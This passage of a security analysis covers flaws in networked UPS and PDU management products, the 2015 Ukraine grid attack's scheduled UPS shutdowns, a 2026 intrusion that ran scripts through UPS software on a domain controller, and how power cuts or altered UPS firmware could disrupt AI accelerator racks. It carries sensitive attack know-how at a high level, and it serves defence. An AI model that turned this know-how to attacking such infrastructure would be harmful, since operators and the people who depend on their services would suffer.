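Eaton's PADM firmware is a worse problem for owners because it will never receive a fix. In *Three Steps To Unauthenticated Root on Eaton / Tripp Lite*, the security company ivision describes taking over a network-connected PDU. Its researchers bypassed the web login to get administrator access, then used two weaknesses in the command line to gain root access, meaning complete control of the device's computer. Administrators can switch the power, but ivision does not report doing so with a load attached.

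The same firmware runs on Tripp Lite UPSs and a network card, so ivision expects them to have the same flaws. It tested only version 15.5.7 but advises owners to assume that every 15.x version is vulnerable. It did not test the 20.x versions and could not get a list of affected products from Eaton.

NVD's *CVE-2026-22621* (2026), the US vulnerability database's entry for one of the command-line weaknesses, labels it "Unsupported When Assigned". The label is accurate, but ivision reported the flaws on 16 January 2026, about ten weeks before Eaton stopped supporting the firmware. Eaton published its advisory in late July and scored the login bypass at 8.6. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-22620* (2026) shows that this score assumes only a low impact on confidentiality and integrity. Those ratings seem too low for a flaw that lets a stranger create administrator accounts, and rating both impacts as high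 would have given a score of 9.8.

ivision held back the technical details because no patch was coming, though it plans to publish them later. It recommends turning off the web and SSH interfaces where possible, limiting access to a few trusted machines and eventually replacing the devices.

Eaton's two firmware-upgrade flaws resemble TLStorm's cloud flaws because the device did not properly check the identity of the server that supplied its firmware. But Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-22613* (2026) gives the M3 card's flaw a score of only 5.7, partly because the attack requires high privileges and a user's action. The attacker would have to intercept an upgrade made through the command line, whereas a Smart-UPS opened its cloud connection automatically.

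Legrand's flaw let people with limited accounts exceed their permissions. Raritan (2026) explains that the PDU's file-copying service ran with root privileges and ignored each user's account limits, so someone with a restricted login could overwrite a configuration file. Server Technology (2026) issued the same warning for its PDUs, which use the same Xerus firmware. An attacker would need a valid login, but a shared monitoring password might be enough.

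The update that fixed this flaw also fixed others in the PDUs' basic networking software. Legrand's *Xerus Firmware Release Notes* (2026) describe two of them as remotely exploitable but do not explain what an attacker could do with them. Even an owner who trusted everyone with a login had good reason to install the update.

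## Two intrusions that used UPS management: Ukraine in 2015 and a Windows network in 2026

Investigators have described two intrusions in which attackers used UPS management. There is no evidence that either involved the flaws in network cards and PDUs that researchers have published since 2022. In December 2015, attackers who had broken into Ukrainian electricity companies deliberately cut power to servers and a telephone exchange by scheduling UPSs to shut down. In November 2026, the security company Symantec reported that an intruder had used a UPS management program to run code on a Windows server that handled logins for a whole network. The intruder apparently wanted control of the computers rather than a power outage.

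### How the attackers reached the Ukrainian UPSs

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The UPSs powered the companies' own servers and telephones, so switching them off could not cause the blackout but could make it harder for the companies to respond.

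Most of the public evidence about the UPSs comes from interviews. A US team that included ICS-CERT, the Department of Homeland Security's group for attacks on industrial systems, travelled to Ukraine and spoke to staff at six organisations. ICS-CERT's public alert of 25 February 2016, *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, reports that the attackers scheduled disconnects of server UPSs through the remote management interface. In a restricted update of 7 March, which later became public, ICS-CERT wrote that scheduling a UPS outage was one of the attackers' first actions "in multiple cases". In 2021, the US government updated the public alert to attribute the attack to Russian state hackers.

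The attackers had probably been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2016) describes how the attackers collected usernames and passwords, partly from the companies' Active Directory servers, which store a Windows network's accounts. They then came back in through the companies' VPNs, which required only a username and password.

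Booz Allen's *When the Lights Went Out* (2016), a reconstruction of the attack, places networked UPSs on both the office network and the separate network for controlling the grid. The data-centre servers and the telephone server were on the office network. The attackers may therefore have been able to reach the UPSs there without entering the control network, which should have been better protected.

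Once they could use the management interface, the attackers needed only its scheduling feature, which lets an administrator switch equipment off at a planned time. It also suited an attacker who expected to lose access. At one company, operators disabled an account the attackers were using at 4:10 p.m., and the attackers switched to another. The operators later shut down the whole control system and then the VPN. None of this would normally cancel a shutdown already stored in a UPS, so someone would have to think of checking the UPS itself.

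No one has reported that the attackers needed a flaw in the UPSs' software. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), published by the US electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found no exploit code in the incident. The attackers repeatedly used functions that the victims' systems already had. ICS-CERT did not explain how they got past any login on the UPSs. They might have used a stolen or default password, or the UPSs might have accepted the same accounts as the rest of the network.

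The attackers in Ukraine controlled the UPSs through ordinary management commands. They also corrupted the firmware in some network routers and in serial-to-Ethernet converters, which connect older substation equipment to a network. The altered firmware makes the attack easy to confuse with TLStorm, especially since Armis cited the attack as a precedent. The attack is good evidence that attackers will use a UPS to cut power, but it isn't evidence that anyone has attacked a UPS's firmware.

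### Which equipment lost power, and when

The published accounts agree that the attackers scheduled UPS shutdowns in advance, but they differ on what lost power and when.

| Account | Equipment affected | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| ICS-CERT, public alert | Servers | Not given |
| ICS-CERT, restricted update | A telephone server at one company and the main data centre at another | Attackers scheduled the data-centre shutdown 30 minutes before the first breaker operation, to happen several hours later |
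| E-ISAC | Buildings or data centres at one company or more | After the blackout began |
| Whitehead and colleagues | Servers at Kyivoblenergo, the telephone exchange at Prykarpattyaoblenergo, and control centres | Attackers scheduled the server shutdown shortly before 3:30 p.m., for later that afternoon |
| Booz Allen | A telephone server and data-centre servers | Scheduled before the breakers opened; power lost afterwards |

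The restricted update is the best source for what happened, because ICS-CERT wrote it soon after the interviews and distinguished between the companies. Whitehead and colleagues, who work for a maker of grid-protection equipment, add the companies' names. Kyivoblenergo supplies the region around Kyiv, and Prykarpattyaoblenergo part of western Ukraine.

The claim that control centres also lost their UPSs has weaker support. Whitehead and colleagues include it in a summary of the attack, but their detailed description mentions only the servers and the telephone exchange. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a case study for the US Department of Energy, also says that the attack affected the control centres' backup power, citing E-ISAC. However, E-ISAC's description of the UPS change refers to "buildings or data centers/closets". The claim may be true, since a control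 centre could be in one of those buildings, but it goes further than E-ISAC's description.

The laboratory's study can also be misread on the timing. One passage refers to the attackers "scheduling" UPSs "to go offline prior to the attack", which could mean that the servers failed before the blackout. A later passage makes clear that the scheduling, not the server failure, came before the blackout.

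The data-centre shutdown may have come too late to do much to prolong the blackout for many customers. The first breaker opened at 3:30 p.m., according to Whitehead and colleagues, so ICS-CERT's account implies that the attackers scheduled the shutdown at about 3 p.m. If the delay of "several hours" was at least three, the servers lost power at 6 p.m. or later. E-ISAC reports that 30 of Kyivoblenergo's substations went off at about 3:35 p.m. and stayed off for three hours, so the servers would have failed at about the time many customers were getting their electricity back. In that case, the shutdown would mainly have disrupted the company's efforts to recover its own computers.

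Whitehead and colleagues put the shutdown "later in the afternoon", when the substations would still have been off. Their paper draws on ICS-CERT's accounts, so the difference may come from loose wording rather than separate evidence. ICS-CERT doesn't say when the telephone server lost power.

### How the shutdowns affected the restoration

ICS-CERT judged that the attackers scheduled the UPS shutdowns to interfere with the companies' efforts to restore power. E-ISAC likewise classifies the shutdowns as a supporting attack, separate from the opening of the breakers.

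The loss of the telephone server had the clearest effect. According to the restricted update, it effectively cut off the company's communications with its regional offices and substations. The attackers had also made it impossible to operate many substations remotely, so the companies had to send technicians to close breakers by hand. Dispatchers coordinating that work would normally use the telephone to find out where each crew was and which lines were safe to energise.

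The attackers also flooded at least one company's call centre with automated calls. That mostly affected customers trying to report outages, whereas the UPS shutdown affected calls between the company's staff. Idaho National Laboratory says the two together "seriously degraded" responders' ability to communicate. But the companies restored power within about six hours, so their staff must have had some other way to coordinate, perhaps mobile phones or radios.

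In the data centre, the UPS shutdown made a second attack worse. The attackers had spread KillDisk, malware that deletes files and corrupts a disk's master boot record, the first part of the disk that a computer reads when it starts. A computer with a damaged boot record may keep running but fail to start again after a restart. ICS-CERT wrote that a reboot brought KillDisk into full effect. Turning the UPS back on might otherwise have been enough to recover many of the servers, but staff would have had to repair or rebuild the machines KillDisk had damaged.

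The accounts differ on how KillDisk and the reboot were connected. Booz Allen thinks the attackers probably set KillDisk to run when a computer restarted, in which case the power cut could have started the damage as well as revealed it. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the malware had its own timer and restarted computers itself after damaging them, so those computers would have failed even if no UPS had cut their power. Both accounts could be true of different machines, since the attackers did not run KillDisk on every computer.

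It is hard to say how much the UPS shutdowns delayed the restoration, because on the same afternoon the attackers also locked operators out of their workstations, wiped computers and destroyed the converters that connected substations to the control centres. Losing the converters probably caused the longest disruption, since neither the companies nor the manufacturer could repair them. More than two months later, the companies were still operating substations by hand.

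ICS-CERT credited the quick recovery to the companies' experience with manual operation and warned that US infrastructure generally relies more on automation. The same UPS shutdowns could therefore cause more trouble for an organisation whose staff cannot work without their servers. In its retrospective *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack*, the industrial security company Dragos writes that utilities already rehearsed for a failed relay, lost communications or an operator's mistake, but that Ukraine showed an attacker could cause several such failures at once.

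The evidence for the UPS shutdowns is good but not conclusive. ICS-CERT's team could not independently examine technical evidence, but found that many separate interviews and some documents supported the same account. E-ISAC gave the attack as a whole its highest credibility rating, partly because investigators had malware samples. It had less evidence about the UPSs, and said there was not enough to prove that the attackers had checked their UPS changes before the blackout. The later studies draw largely on these early reports, so their agreement adds little confirmation.

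### Why a power-event script can give control of a server

The 2026 intrusion involved a program on a server rather than a UPS's own network card. The program was CyberPower's PowerPanel Business, which manages UPSs for small and medium-sized organisations. (PowerPanel Enterprise, in which Trellix found flaws in 2023, is a separate product for data centres.)

An orderly shutdown can require different steps at each site, such as stopping virtual machines in a particular order. PowerPanel Business therefore lets an administrator choose a script (a file of commands) for it to run when it detects a power event such as an outage or a voltage drop.

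According to Symantec's *Behind the Power Outage* (2026), this feature appeals to intruders because an administrator can manage the program over the network through a web console, and because the program runs its scripts as SYSTEM, a built-in Windows account with almost complete control of the computer.

The UPS software runs as a background service because it has to work when nobody is logged in. It also needs enough rights to stop other programs and shut down Windows. Its web console saves administrators from visiting each server. Together, these features let anyone who can administer the software run any program on the server, with more rights than most of the server's legitimate users have.

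Those servers also tend to be important, because an organisation is most likely to install the software on machines that must shut down cleanly, such as database servers, file servers, virtual machine hosts and domain controllers. A domain controller checks logins for a whole Windows network and holds a copy of the Active Directory database, which includes scrambled versions of users' passwords. Someone who controls it can usually gain control of most other Windows computers in the organisation.

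PowerPanel Business has its own administrator password, so installing it on a domain controller creates a second way to break into that server. An organisation might limit Windows administrator accounts to a few people and require multifactor authentication for them, but leave the UPS software with a weak password. Whoever installed the UPS may not have realised that this password also protected every account on the network.

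### What the intruder did with PowerPanel Business

In the intrusion that Symantec investigated, the software was running on a domain controller. The attacker uploaded scripts through its web console and had the PowerPanel service run them. The scripts downloaded more tools, loaded a program directly into memory, and used built-in Windows tools to collect data from the Active Directory database. The attacker kept adjusting the scripts until the collection worked, then used the same method to start an implant, a malicious program that stayed running on the server.

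Symantec has strong evidence that the attacker worked through PowerPanel Business. Windows records of which program started which trace the attack's commands, including the one that launched the implant, back to the PowerPanel service. Symantec also found traces of the uploaded scripts on the disk. Unlike the research on the Vertiv card or the iBoot-PDU, this was a real attack on a working network.

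The method was hard to spot because the software was working as designed. A security team would have seen a power-management program running a script, which happens in a normal shutdown. The attacker also gave the scripts names that resembled the product's own files. The attacker did not have to corrupt the server's memory or install a new Windows service, either of which might have set off an alarm. Symantec compares the method to the misuse of backup software and remote-support tools, which companies already trust.

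An unexpected script on a day without a power problem would still be suspicious. But to notice it, someone would have to compare the server's activity with the UPS's record of power events, and in many organisations different people look after the server and the UPS.

### How the intruder got into the console

Symantec did not determine how the attacker gained access to the web console. It lists several possibilities from public advisories on PowerPanel Business: hard-coded credentials, a default administrator password, and a flaw in how the software handled uploaded files. The attacker could also have stolen an administrator's password.

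One published flaw fits part of this description. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2023-25132* (2023), a database entry, describes an upload flaw that let remote attackers run operating-system commands in version 4.8.6 and earlier. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.1, even though an attacker needs high privileges to use it. The entry lists no known exploitation, and no evidence shows that the intruder in Symantec's case used the flaw.

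The attacker's route may not matter much. Someone with an administrator's password would not need a flaw, because administrators can normally choose a script. An update could remove a fixed password or an upload bug, but anyone with a valid login could still use the script feature.

The attacker had probably already got into the victim's network by some other means, since few organisations deliberately expose a domain controller, the network's central login server, to the internet. If so, the attacker used PowerPanel Business to turn access to an ordinary computer, or one stolen password, into control of the domain controller.

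### Whether the intruder wanted to cut the power

Symantec's key findings don't describe a power outage or any attempt to switch off a UPS, despite the title *Behind the Power Outage*. They also don't identify the attacker or the victim. The attacker revised the scripts several times, which would have been very slow if each attempt had to wait for a real power failure.

An intruder with administrator access to the software could probably also have shut down the UPS, but that would have turned off the server they had just taken over and alerted its owner. Someone who collects passwords and installs a lasting implant usually wants to stay unnoticed, so cutting the power was probably not the aim at that stage. It could have been a later aim, because the intruder would still have had the same access.

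The attackers in Ukraine used passwords from the Windows network to reach the UPSs, while the intruder in Symantec's case used UPS software to collect passwords from a Windows network. An organisation's power management and its login system can therefore each give access to the other. An intruder who copied an Active Directory database could go on to do what the attackers did in Ukraine if the organisation's UPS cards accepted the same passwords.

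Armis and Claroty both suggested that attackers might use power equipment as a base for reaching other computers, and Symantec's case partly confirms this. It shows that intruders see value in UPS products beyond the power supply, but the attacker's code ran on a Windows server, where security software can record what programs do. There is less evidence that intruders have hidden on a UPS's network card or inside a PDU.

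These two cases don't show how common such intrusions are. CISA's 2022 notice confirms that attackers broke into other UPSs but doesn't specify what they did there. Killnet's claim to have accessed 120,000 UPSs is unverified, so it doesn't belong with these confirmed cases.

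## What loss of power or altered firmware could do to accelerator racks

The attackers in Ukraine used UPSs to switch off ordinary servers and a telephone exchange. No public report describes anyone doing this to a rack of AI accelerators, the GPUs and similar chips that train and run AI models, but manufacturers' specifications and operators' records of ordinary failures allow a rough estimate of the effects. A power cut would waste a fairly predictable amount of computing time. The evidence that it would damage the accelerators is much weaker.

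### How a current accelerator rack gets its power

NVIDIA's current large racks each hold 72 GPUs, which do not plug into ordinary power outlets. NVIDIA (2025) describes the power supply in its guide to the DGX GB200, a rack that draws about 120 kilowatts. Heavy cables called power whips bring alternating current from a panel elsewhere in the room to several power shelves in the rack. The shelves convert it to direct current at about 50 volts and feed it into a busbar, a thick metal conductor that runs up the back of the rack. The trays that hold the GPUs clip onto the busbar.

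The rack has eight power shelves, each with six power supplies that together can deliver 33 kilowatts. The shelves are in an N+N arrangement, so half of them can carry the whole load. Four shelves provide 132 kilowatts, a little more than the rack needs.

The margin disappears in the next model, the GB300 NVL72. Lenovo rates its version at 135 kilowatts, with peaks of up to 155, and sells it with six power shelves, or eight for redundancy. If an operator split the eight shelves evenly between two feeds and one feed failed, the other four would provide only 132 kilowatts. Judging from these ratings, the rack might have to slow its GPUs to keep running, but Lenovo does not describe what happens when a feed fails.

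NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which NVIDIA says is in full production, needs even more power. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack. The next generation, expected by 2027 according to Electronic Design's *Taking the Data Center to the Next Level*, will take 800-volt direct current, which will change much of the equipment between the UPS and the chips.

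The GB300's power shelves store some energy, but far too little to replace a UPS. According to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, they contain capacitors that hold 65 joules per GPU. The total for 72 GPUs, 4,680 joules, would run a 135-kilowatt rack for about 35 milliseconds. NVIDIA added the capacitors to smooth rapid changes in the load and does not describe them as a backup.

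Lenovo's parts lists include no batteries. Some similar racks may have them, since the controller for one Vera Rubin power shelf has connections labelled for battery backup units. Racks without batteries need UPSs elsewhere in the building to protect them against a longer outage. NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications* for its older H100 servers requires facility-level UPSs to support every feed.

### Where the remote switch is

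Lenovo's GB300 rack can have a remote power switch in its power shelves, which have taken over that function from the rack PDU. Lenovo's parts lists for the rack include power whips but no rack PDU, so an attacker has no remotely switched outlets to turn off.

Flex's *Power shelf for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) describes a 110-kilowatt shelf with its own small networked controller. An administrator can use it to turn the whole shelf or a single power supply on or off, restart the rack's power, and install firmware. In the DGX GB200, the power shelves are on the same management network as the controllers of the GPU trays and network switches. An intruder who reached that network and had valid credentials might be able to turn off a rack without accessing a UPS or PDU.

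None of the flaws covered in earlier sections is in a power-shelf controller. The lack of published flaws may mean only that few outside researchers have examined these controllers. Flex's datasheet mentions a hardware root of trust, which normally helps a device check its own firmware, but gives no details.

Rack PDUs are still common in data centres that use smaller AI systems. NVIDIA's DGX B300, an eight-GPU server that draws about 14.5 kilowatts, comes in two versions, one for a busbar and one for "a traditional data center power distribution unit". The PDU version has 12 power supplies and needs only six, so if they are split evenly between two feeds, it can keep running when one feed fails. Whether software can switch the outlets depends on which PDU the owner buys.

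### Which flawed products could be in an AI hall

The best-known flaws are in equipment that is much too small for these racks.

| Equipment | Power it can supply | Power it draws |
|---|---|---|
| iBoot-PDU with one 10-amp inlet, at 240 volts | 2.4 kW | – |
| Typical line-interactive UPS, the design of most Smart-UPS models | Up to about 5 kVA | – |
| Eight-GPU DGX B300 server | – | 14.5 kW |
| DGX GB200 rack | – | About 120 kW |
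| GB300 NVL72 rack | – | 135 kW, with peaks of 155 kW |
| Large double-conversion UPS | Up to about 1,500 kVA | – |

Some iBoot-PDUs have two inlets, and Dataprobe's *iBootPDU Series Datasheet* says that each can carry its full rated load. Two 20-amp inlets at 240 volts would supply 9.6 kilowatts, which is double the highest figure given earlier for this product but only 7% of a GB300 rack's rating. The DGX B300's power cords also would not fit the outlets that Dataprobe lists for its international 10-amp model, because the cords use a larger type of connector.

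A Smart-UPS has a similar limitation. Even a 20 kVA unit, which would be large for the range, could support only one DGX B300. In an AI hall, a Smart-UPS or iBoot-PDU is more likely to power a router, an access-control system or a small management server.

The flaw most relevant to a large AI hall is probably the one that let an attacker run commands on Schneider Electric's Galaxy UPSs without logging in. A double-conversion UPS at the upper end of the capacity range could supply about ten GB300 racks. Vertiv's RDU101 and IS-UNITY cards may also be relevant, since they can manage larger UPSs and give an administrator an "output off" command.

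In halls with PDU-fed servers, the flaws in rack PDUs from Eaton, Raritan and Server Technology could matter too.

NVIDIA names Eaton, Schneider Electric and Vertiv as partners for the power systems of its future 800-volt data centres. AI halls therefore probably contain equipment from these companies, but the partnerships do not show that any hall uses the flawed models. For example, Vertiv's power shelf qualified for GB200 and GB300 racks is a different product from its flawed UPS cards. No operator of a large AI data centre appears to have published its UPS models and firmware versions.

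### Why one failed rack can stop a whole training run

Large models are usually trained on thousands of accelerators. In each step, groups of accelerators process different data and compute how the model should change. They then combine their results so that every group starts the next step with the same model.

A training step can't finish until results arrive from all the accelerators. If a rack loses power, its results never arrive and the other accelerators wait. The communication software generally needs to know every member of the group when it starts, so the operator can't simply continue without the missing machines. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that the usual result at Meta is that every machine restarts from the most recent checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state.

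The expected loss from one stoppage is therefore:

$$\text{accelerator-hours lost} = N \times \left(\frac{T}{2} + R\right)$$

If a power failure in some racks stops a whole run, the average loss is N × (T/2 + R) accelerator-hours. N is the number of accelerators in the run, including those that still have power. T is the number of hours between checkpoints, and a failure at a random moment wastes half of that time on average. R is the number of hours needed to restart the run. With 10,000 accelerators, hourly checkpoints and a half-hour restart, the loss is 10,000 × (0.5 + 0.5), or 10,000 accelerator-hours.

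### What recent training runs would lose

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a Korean-led training run on 60 servers with eight GPUs each. During the longest phase, the run saved a checkpoint every 2.23 hours, and loading the checkpoint and training data after a restart took 33 minutes on average. An interruption to the whole run would therefore lose about 800 GPU-hours on average, counting half a checkpoint interval of work plus the reload time.

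| Run | N | T | R | Expected loss in accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 10,000 | 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 10,000 |
| Lablup's cluster | 480 | 2.23 hours | 0.55 hours | About 800 |
| Meta's system, if all of it stopped | 100,000 | 0.56 hours | 0.17 hours | About 44,000 |

Lablup also measured the work lost in 23 abnormal stops. The average was 0.98 hours, slightly less than the 1.12 hours that the formula predicts for a 2.23-hour interval. The close match is partly coincidence, because operators deliberately caused some of the stops soon after a checkpoint, and some stops came from phases with different intervals.

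The restart time is the weaker part of the estimate, because loading is only the last stage of a recovery, after someone has found the fault and replaced or excluded the bad machine. Lablup reports a median downtime of 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours with manual recovery. Using those figures for R raises the expected loss to about 1,400 and 2,100 GPU-hours, respectively.

The operator could reduce the loss by saving more often. A standard formula for the best interval, the Young/Daly model, balances the time spent saving against the work lost in failures:

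$$T_{\text{opt}} = \sqrt{2\delta M}$$

Here δ is the time one save takes and M is the average time between failures. Lablup estimated δ at 18 seconds and M at 56.2 hours, which gives an interval of about 45 minutes. Saving at that interval instead of every 2.23 hours would cut the expected loss from about 800 GPU-hours to about 440. Frequent checkpoints therefore add little overhead and limit the work lost to a malicious power cut as well as to ordinary faults.

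The figures for Meta are for a much larger system, with 100,000 GPUs. Each step takes about 20 seconds, and the system saves a permanent checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. Restarting all the GPUs together takes up to 10 minutes. If they all stopped at once, the formula gives a loss of about 44,000 GPU-hours. That assumes the power is already back and the hardware is healthy, so a real outage would probably lose more.

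Even so, one extra stoppage would be a small addition to the failures such a system already has. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a 100,000-GPU run has a failure every 18 minutes, or about 80 a day. An attacker who cut power to one rack once would add one more to that total. (Their estimate that a conventional run at this scale would spend only 44% of its time training counts the 10 minutes of recovery but not the repeated work.)

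Ordinary power failures seem to cause few of these stoppages, at least at Meta. Its list of 678 interruptions to a job on about 32,000 GPUs has no category for power, although some power faults may be counted under "system reboot" or "unknown". *GoCkpt* (2025), however, describes a training run that restarted more than 105 times, with power outages among the causes. *SPARe* (2026) lists sudden power changes among the faults that can take a server out of a large cluster.

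### Losing one rack compared with losing a hall

New training methods could greatly reduce the computing time lost when one rack fails. Meta's method divides the run into 10 to 20 replicas, each with a full copy of the model. If a server fails, only its replica restarts, and the others continue without it. In a test with about 98,000 GPUs, this reduced how long the whole run stopped from 10 minutes to 3. Stopping 100,000 GPUs for three minutes wastes 5,000 GPU-hours, and the failed replica loses more time while it recovers.

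*PHOENIX* (2026) proposes replacing failed machines while the job is running, so that the job repeats at most the interrupted step. The method needs working machines that still hold a current copy of the model. If a UPS failure shut down every machine with a copy, the operator would have to restart from the last permanent checkpoint.

Meta keeps each replica within one building or section of a building, and spreads the replicas over several buildings. A power cut in one hall might therefore stop a few replicas and leave the rest running. Meta chose this layout to suit its network, but it should also limit the damage an attacker could do through one hall's UPSs.

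Spare machines can only cover small losses. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for the 60 in use, and the spares were often already occupied. NVIDIA recommended putting at most four DGX H100 servers in a rack. If Lablup's racks held four servers each, a power loss to one rack would have left the run at least one server short until power returned.

Recovery after losing a whole hall would also take longer than the restart times above, because staff would have to restore power and cooling and check the equipment before reloading the model. NVIDIA's guide to the DGX GB200 gives a set order for cold-starting a rack and checks to make afterwards. The sudden loss of a large load can also disturb the electricity grid.

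The formula applies only to training. Accelerators that answer users' requests would lose the requests in progress but could reload the same model and start again. The main harm would be downtime, which depends on whether another data centre has enough spare capacity.

### Could repeated power cuts damage the hardware?

Someone who controls a switch can turn the power off and on repeatedly. A limited search found no public test of repeated power cycling on AI accelerators or complete accelerator racks. The available evidence comes from other equipment or from general models of wear.

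One concern is inrush current, the surge when equipment is switched on, which switched PDUs limit by turning on their outlets one after another. In a busbar rack, the power shelves are between the surge and the GPUs. Flex's shelves have a connection for coordinating their start-up. There seem to be no published measurements of how a whole accelerator rack's inrush current affects its parts over many restarts.

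Thermal stress is better understood in general. The materials in a chip package or power module expand by different amounts as they heat up, so repeated heating and cooling can eventually crack the joints between them. *On Reliability-Aware Server Consolidation in Cloud Datacenters* (2017) includes this effect when it estimates the cost of turning servers off to save energy. It assumes that each cycle shortens the life of processors and disks but does not measure the damage on real servers.

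*Thermal Design of Power Electronic Circuits* (2016) describes a magnet power supply at the Swiss Light Source, a particle accelerator. After about seven and a half years and more than 300 million cycles, two of its power transistors failed within a month. The engineers thought power cycling was the probable cause. An attacker could not restart a server rack anywhere near that many times without someone noticing. However, those transistors carried a varying current in a very different machine, so we cannot use their cycle count to estimate how many restarts a GPU can survive.

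The effect on newer power converters is less certain. *GaN Power Devices and Converter Architectures for AI Data Centers* (2026) lists start-up and shutdown among the stresses that can wear out converters made with gallium nitride, a semiconductor that wastes less energy than silicon. It says that standard qualification tests do not reproduce everything these converters experience in use, and recommends testing them with repeated power cycles and surges. This supports more testing but doesn't show that a few restarts would break them.

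Accelerators' power draw also varies widely during normal work. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes sudden jumps during training, with peaks close to the hardware's maximum rating. Hardware designers must therefore have allowed for frequent changes in load. But a GPU stays warm when it pauses between steps and can cool to room temperature when it loses power, so experience with ordinary training only partly shows how power loss would affect it.

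The risk to stored data is easier to limit. If a power cut leaves a checkpoint incomplete, the operator can go back to an earlier one, provided the training system kept it. Lablup's storage grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days, mostly from accumulated checkpoints, so Lablup seems to have kept many old ones. *GoCkpt* mentions checkpoint corruption and power outages in the same training run but does not say that one caused the other.

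In the DGX GB200, the drives inside the GPU trays mainly hold temporary copies of data from shared storage. NVIDIA combines them for speed, with no protection if a drive fails. Losing these copies would be inconvenient but should not destroy the training data or the main checkpoints. An outage that also hit the shared storage would be more serious, especially if that storage had no protection against sudden power loss.

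A very large run could have trouble even if restarts rarely break anything. If one GPU in a thousand failed to restart (an illustrative rate, as there is no published one), a 100,000-GPU cluster would have to replace or work around 100 of them. Lenovo recommends keeping spare trays equal to at least 2% of those in use, which would cover such a loss if the spares were on site.

The more certain effect of repeated power cuts is lost time. Each cut wastes work and requires another restart, and the operator may keep the racks off until someone finds the cause.

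### Altered firmware that removes the backup

Armis made a Smart-UPS overheat and smoke by replacing its firmware. No one has publicly demonstrated this on the large UPSs that would supply an AI hall, or publicly tested a UPS with altered firmware while it powered an accelerator. The rest of this section is therefore inference from how the equipment works.

The simplest malicious change would be to stop the UPS from switching to its battery when the mains fails. The servers would run normally until the mains failed. Flex says its power supplies can keep working for more than 20 milliseconds without input, which covers the changeover of up to about 10 milliseconds when a UPS leaves bypass. That is far too short to last until a backup generator starts, which normally takes at least several seconds.

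A second feed would help if one UPS turned off its output. During a mains failure, that feed would depend on its own UPS. If that UPS was working, the rack would stay on, perhaps at reduced speed. If the attacker had changed the firmware of both UPSs, the rack would lose power, and the loss to the run would be the one calculated above.

### False readings from the UPS

Altered firmware could also report that a failing battery was healthy, or that the UPS was protecting the load when it was not. Staff might then put off replacing the battery or not notice that the load had no backup power. An attacker could send a false low-battery warning, which might trigger an orderly shutdown of the servers.

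Independent measurements would expose some of this. A power shelf can detect whether it is receiving alternating current, so it would be hard to conceal that a UPS had turned off its output. The shelf can't measure how much charge is left in the UPS's battery, so staff would need a separate battery monitor or a test in which the battery carries a real load.

### Abnormal output

The most worrying possibility is that a UPS might supply the wrong voltage, frequency or waveform. But several stages of conversion separate the UPS from the accelerator. The power supply converts alternating current to direct current and holds it near 50 volts, and further converters reduce it to the low voltage the chip uses. Flex's power supplies accept 346 to 480 volts at 47 to 63 hertz and have protection against input voltage that is too high or too low. If the UPS's output strayed outside those ranges, I would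 expect the power supplies to shut down in most cases. The rack would then lose some or all of its power, but the GPUs would probably be unharmed.

A severe enough disturbance might damage the power supplies before their protection took effect. Its maximum severity depends on the UPS's circuits, which may block some faults and allow others, as those in the Smart-UPS did.

*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* reports that specifications from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware designs, allow a power supply's output voltage to vary by about 3% during sudden changes in load. The usual tests vary how much power the chips draw, so they do not show what would happen if altered firmware caused a UPS to supply a distorted waveform.

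An ordinary circuit breaker opens when too much current flows, so it would protect the cables from a short circuit or an overload. But it would not react to a distorted waveform or a moderately high voltage if the current stayed within its limit.

Redundant feeds offer better protection, as long as the rack keeps them separate. If one UPS produced abnormal power, the shelves connected to it could shut down while the others continued. Alternatively, an automatic transfer switch can move equipment from a bad supply to a good one. Flex also makes a version of its Vera Rubin shelf with one. The switch would have to recognise the fault, and the remaining UPS would need enough capacity for the extra load. As with PDUs, two different UPS models would be safer, because the same altered file might work on two identical ones.

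## Firmware signing, patching and isolated management networks

Using two different UPS models limits what one altered firmware file can do, and a signature check should keep the file from running. But most of the published flaws, and both of the known intrusions, did not involve altered UPS firmware. A signature check does not stop someone who logs in with a default password and sends an ordinary "output off" command. Owners therefore need other defences too, each of which makes the equipment less convenient to use or adds upkeep.

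For four of these defences, the table shows which attacks each would probably have stopped. Nobody has repeated the attacks with the defences in place, so these judgements are inferences from the published accounts.

| Attack | Signed firmware | Isolated network | Cloud access and unused protocols off | No remote switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware sent to a Smart-UPS through its cloud connection | Yes | If it blocks outgoing connections | Yes | No |
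| Code installed on an iBoot-PDU through the cloud | If the check covers web pages | If it blocks outgoing connections | Yes | Power cut only |
| Login bypass on a Vertiv card | No | Unless the attacker gets past the gateway | No | Power cut only |
| Logins with default passwords | No | Unless the attacker gets past the gateway | No | Power cut only |
| UPS shutdowns in Ukraine | No | Perhaps | Probably not | Yes |
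| Scripts run through PowerPanel Business | No | Perhaps | No | No |

### Signed firmware and secure boot

A device can check a signature when it receives an update and again each time it starts. The start-up check is called secure boot. A small program that nobody can change after manufacture, usually fixed in the processor, verifies the next program before running it. Each program then verifies the one after it until the full firmware is running. Secure boot therefore catches firmware that bypassed the update function, for example because someone wrote it directly to a memory chip.

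The device should also refuse to install older firmware versions. These still carry valid signatures from the manufacturer, so an attacker could otherwise install one with a known flaw.

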